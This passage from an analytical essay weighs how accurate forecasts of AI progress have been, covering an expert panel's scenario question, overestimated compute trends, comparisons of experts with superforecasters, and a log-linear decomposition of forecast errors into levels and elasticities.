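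Panelists have also raised their forecasts of AI's importance. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, their average forecast for 2040, on a ten-level scale for ranking technologies, rose by 0.20 among experts and 0.39 among superforecasters. If forecasters use all the available evidence, their revisions should average zero over time. One upward revision is weak evidence of a bias, but several in a row would suggest that the panel's initial forecasts are too low.

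### The scenario question

The panel's most quoted result came from a question about three scenarios for 2030. In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Bouchard (2025) objected that even the "slow progress" scenario describes a great deal of progress. In it, AI handles about half of all freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots unload dishwashers in some homes. The question offered no scenario with less progress. Bouchard argued that this could anchor respondents, who might treat the slow scenario as the least that could reasonably happen.

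Connacher Murphy, one of the report's authors, replied that respondents choose the scenario that *best* matches reality, so those who expect almost no progress can still choose the slow one. A question with more scenarios would have taken longer to answer, and other questions in the survey cover a wider range of outcomes. Some panelists had the opposite complaint, that AI had already reached the slow scenario.

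Murphy's reply explains how a sceptic should answer, but it doesn't show that the wording had no effect. To test this, the institute would have to give a random half of the panel different scenarios. Murphy says that the panel includes tests of framing and that the results will follow.

Bouchard also objected to how the institute interpreted the answers. The question asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, but the institute reported the average answer for rapid progress, 23 percent, as the chance of rapid progress. An expert who is certain that 23 percent of the panel will choose that scenario gives the same answer as one who sees a 23 percent chance that everybody will. Murphy defended asking people to predict a vote because it provides a way to resolve a question that has no clear factual answer. Still, the institute was right to change its report,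 which now describes the figure as a share of panelists. This result shouldn't be used as a probability in a forecast. The objection doesn't apply to the questions about benchmarks and time horizons, which have measurable answers.

### Forecasts that were too high

Some well-known forecasts of AI's inputs were too high, so past errors don't imply that forecasters should always raise their estimates. In 2018, OpenAI estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase each year. Later analyses with more data put the doubling time at about six months. One tournament team calculated that the largest run of 2021 would have cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion if the earlier trend had continued. Another team put actual costs at around $10 million.

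This simple extrapolation from data did much worse than a cautious expert would have. Its failure may also help explain why the tournament's participants made poor forecasts a year later. They had just seen a famous trend break, and many of them estimated current costs and applied only a modest multiplier.

Cotra's 2020 forecast of a $1 billion training run by 2025 also looked too high for a time. In 2022 she judged it less likely, and Epoch AI's estimate of the most expensive run as of 2023 was less than a tenth of that. Yet her forecast of the price of computing was certain to end up closer than the superforecasters'. She forecast one input too high and another too low, so correcting all of her forecasts by the same factor would have made one of them worse.

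### Experts, superforecasters and models

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate across all 38 resolved questions. But those questions ranged from nuclear weapons to renewable energy, and the two groups' accuracy could have differed on AI.

The benchmark contests give mixed evidence. Sarma and colleagues report that Steinhardt and the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, made the best-calibrated forecasts for 2023, while the superforecasters on another platform, Hypermind, underestimated progress the most. Machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved since the first contest, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, however, claims that experts underestimated progress even more than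 the forecasters did. The two accounts may describe different experts, since a researcher who enters a forecasting contest has probably thought about the question longer than one who answers a general survey.

| Forecast | Closest | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Energy costs in 2019 | Models, for five of six technologies | Both methods' medians mostly too high |
| Largest training run by the end of 2024 | Experts rather than superforecasters | Superforecasters too low |
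| Computation per dollar | Cotra rather than superforecasters | Both too low |
| MATH and MMLU, 2023 contest | Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt | Superforecasters too low |
| All 38 tournament questions | Experts and superforecasters about equal | Too low on three AI benchmarks |

Forecasting models have clearly outperformed expert elicitation only in energy. No study of AI has compared elicited forecasts with those of several models, all made on the same date for the same outcomes. The scattered evidence doesn't favour the models much. OpenAI's compute trend was far too steep, while Ho and colleagues' linear trend in the abilities of leading AI models was slightly too low for the year after September 2024.

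### Levels and elasticities

These results are all about levels, such as a cost in 2019 or a score in 2026. A forecast of a level can go wrong in three ways, which are easiest to see in logarithms. Let x be the log of the budget relative to some reference budget. A forecaster expects the budget x̂ and believes that the log of the outcome is â + ε̂x, while in truth it is a + εx. The error is then

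actual − forecast = (a − â) + (ε − ε̂)x + ε̂(x − x̂)

The first term is the error in the predicted outcome at the reference budget, the second is the error in the elasticity, and the third is the error in the predicted budget. Comparing one forecast with one outcome gives only the sum of the three.

In a hypothetical case, a forecaster expects a laboratory to spend $100 million and score 50 percent on a benchmark, but it spends $400 million and scores 70 percent. If she assumed an elasticity of score with respect to spending of 0.24, she would have forecast 70 percent for the larger budget, so her only error was about how much the laboratory would spend. If she assumed 0.10, she would have forecast 57 percent, and the other 13 points come from underestimating the effect of spending. The tournament and the panel didn't record forecasters' elasticities, which are needed to distinguish these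 cases.

Many of the energy elicitations asked for costs at several research budgets, so they recorded how much experts expected spending to matter. But only one course of spending actually happened, so we can't observe what costs would have been at the other budgets. Suppose a solar expert forecast 10 cents with a small research budget and 8 cents with a budget ten times as large. If subsidies and larger factories cut every solar cost in half, the true figures would be 5 and 4 cents. Both forecasts would be twice the true cost, but the expert's elasticity of cost with respect to research spending, −0.10, would be exactly right. The failure of the cost forecasts is therefore a good reason to distrust the experts' cost levels and narrow ranges, but it isn't evidence for or against their view of research spending.

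The models that forecast more accurately than the experts can't estimate the effect of research spending, because they don't include it. When production grows at a steady rate, Wright's law and Moore's law give the same forecast, so their accuracy doesn't tell us whether production or something else brought costs down.

The panel could begin to collect the missing data with little extra work. The survey that covered LiveCodeBench Pro also asked members how much capacity the world's largest data centres would have by the end of 2030. The median expert forecast 92 gigawatts, up from 36 in 2024, and the International Energy Agency's projections range from 62 to 108. If members had also given the coding score they expected at 62 gigawatts and at 108, each member's answers would have implied an elasticity of score with respect to capacity. That elasticity would reflect what members infer from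 learning the capacity, not the effect of adding it, but it would help separate their errors about inputs from their errors about what those inputs achieve.
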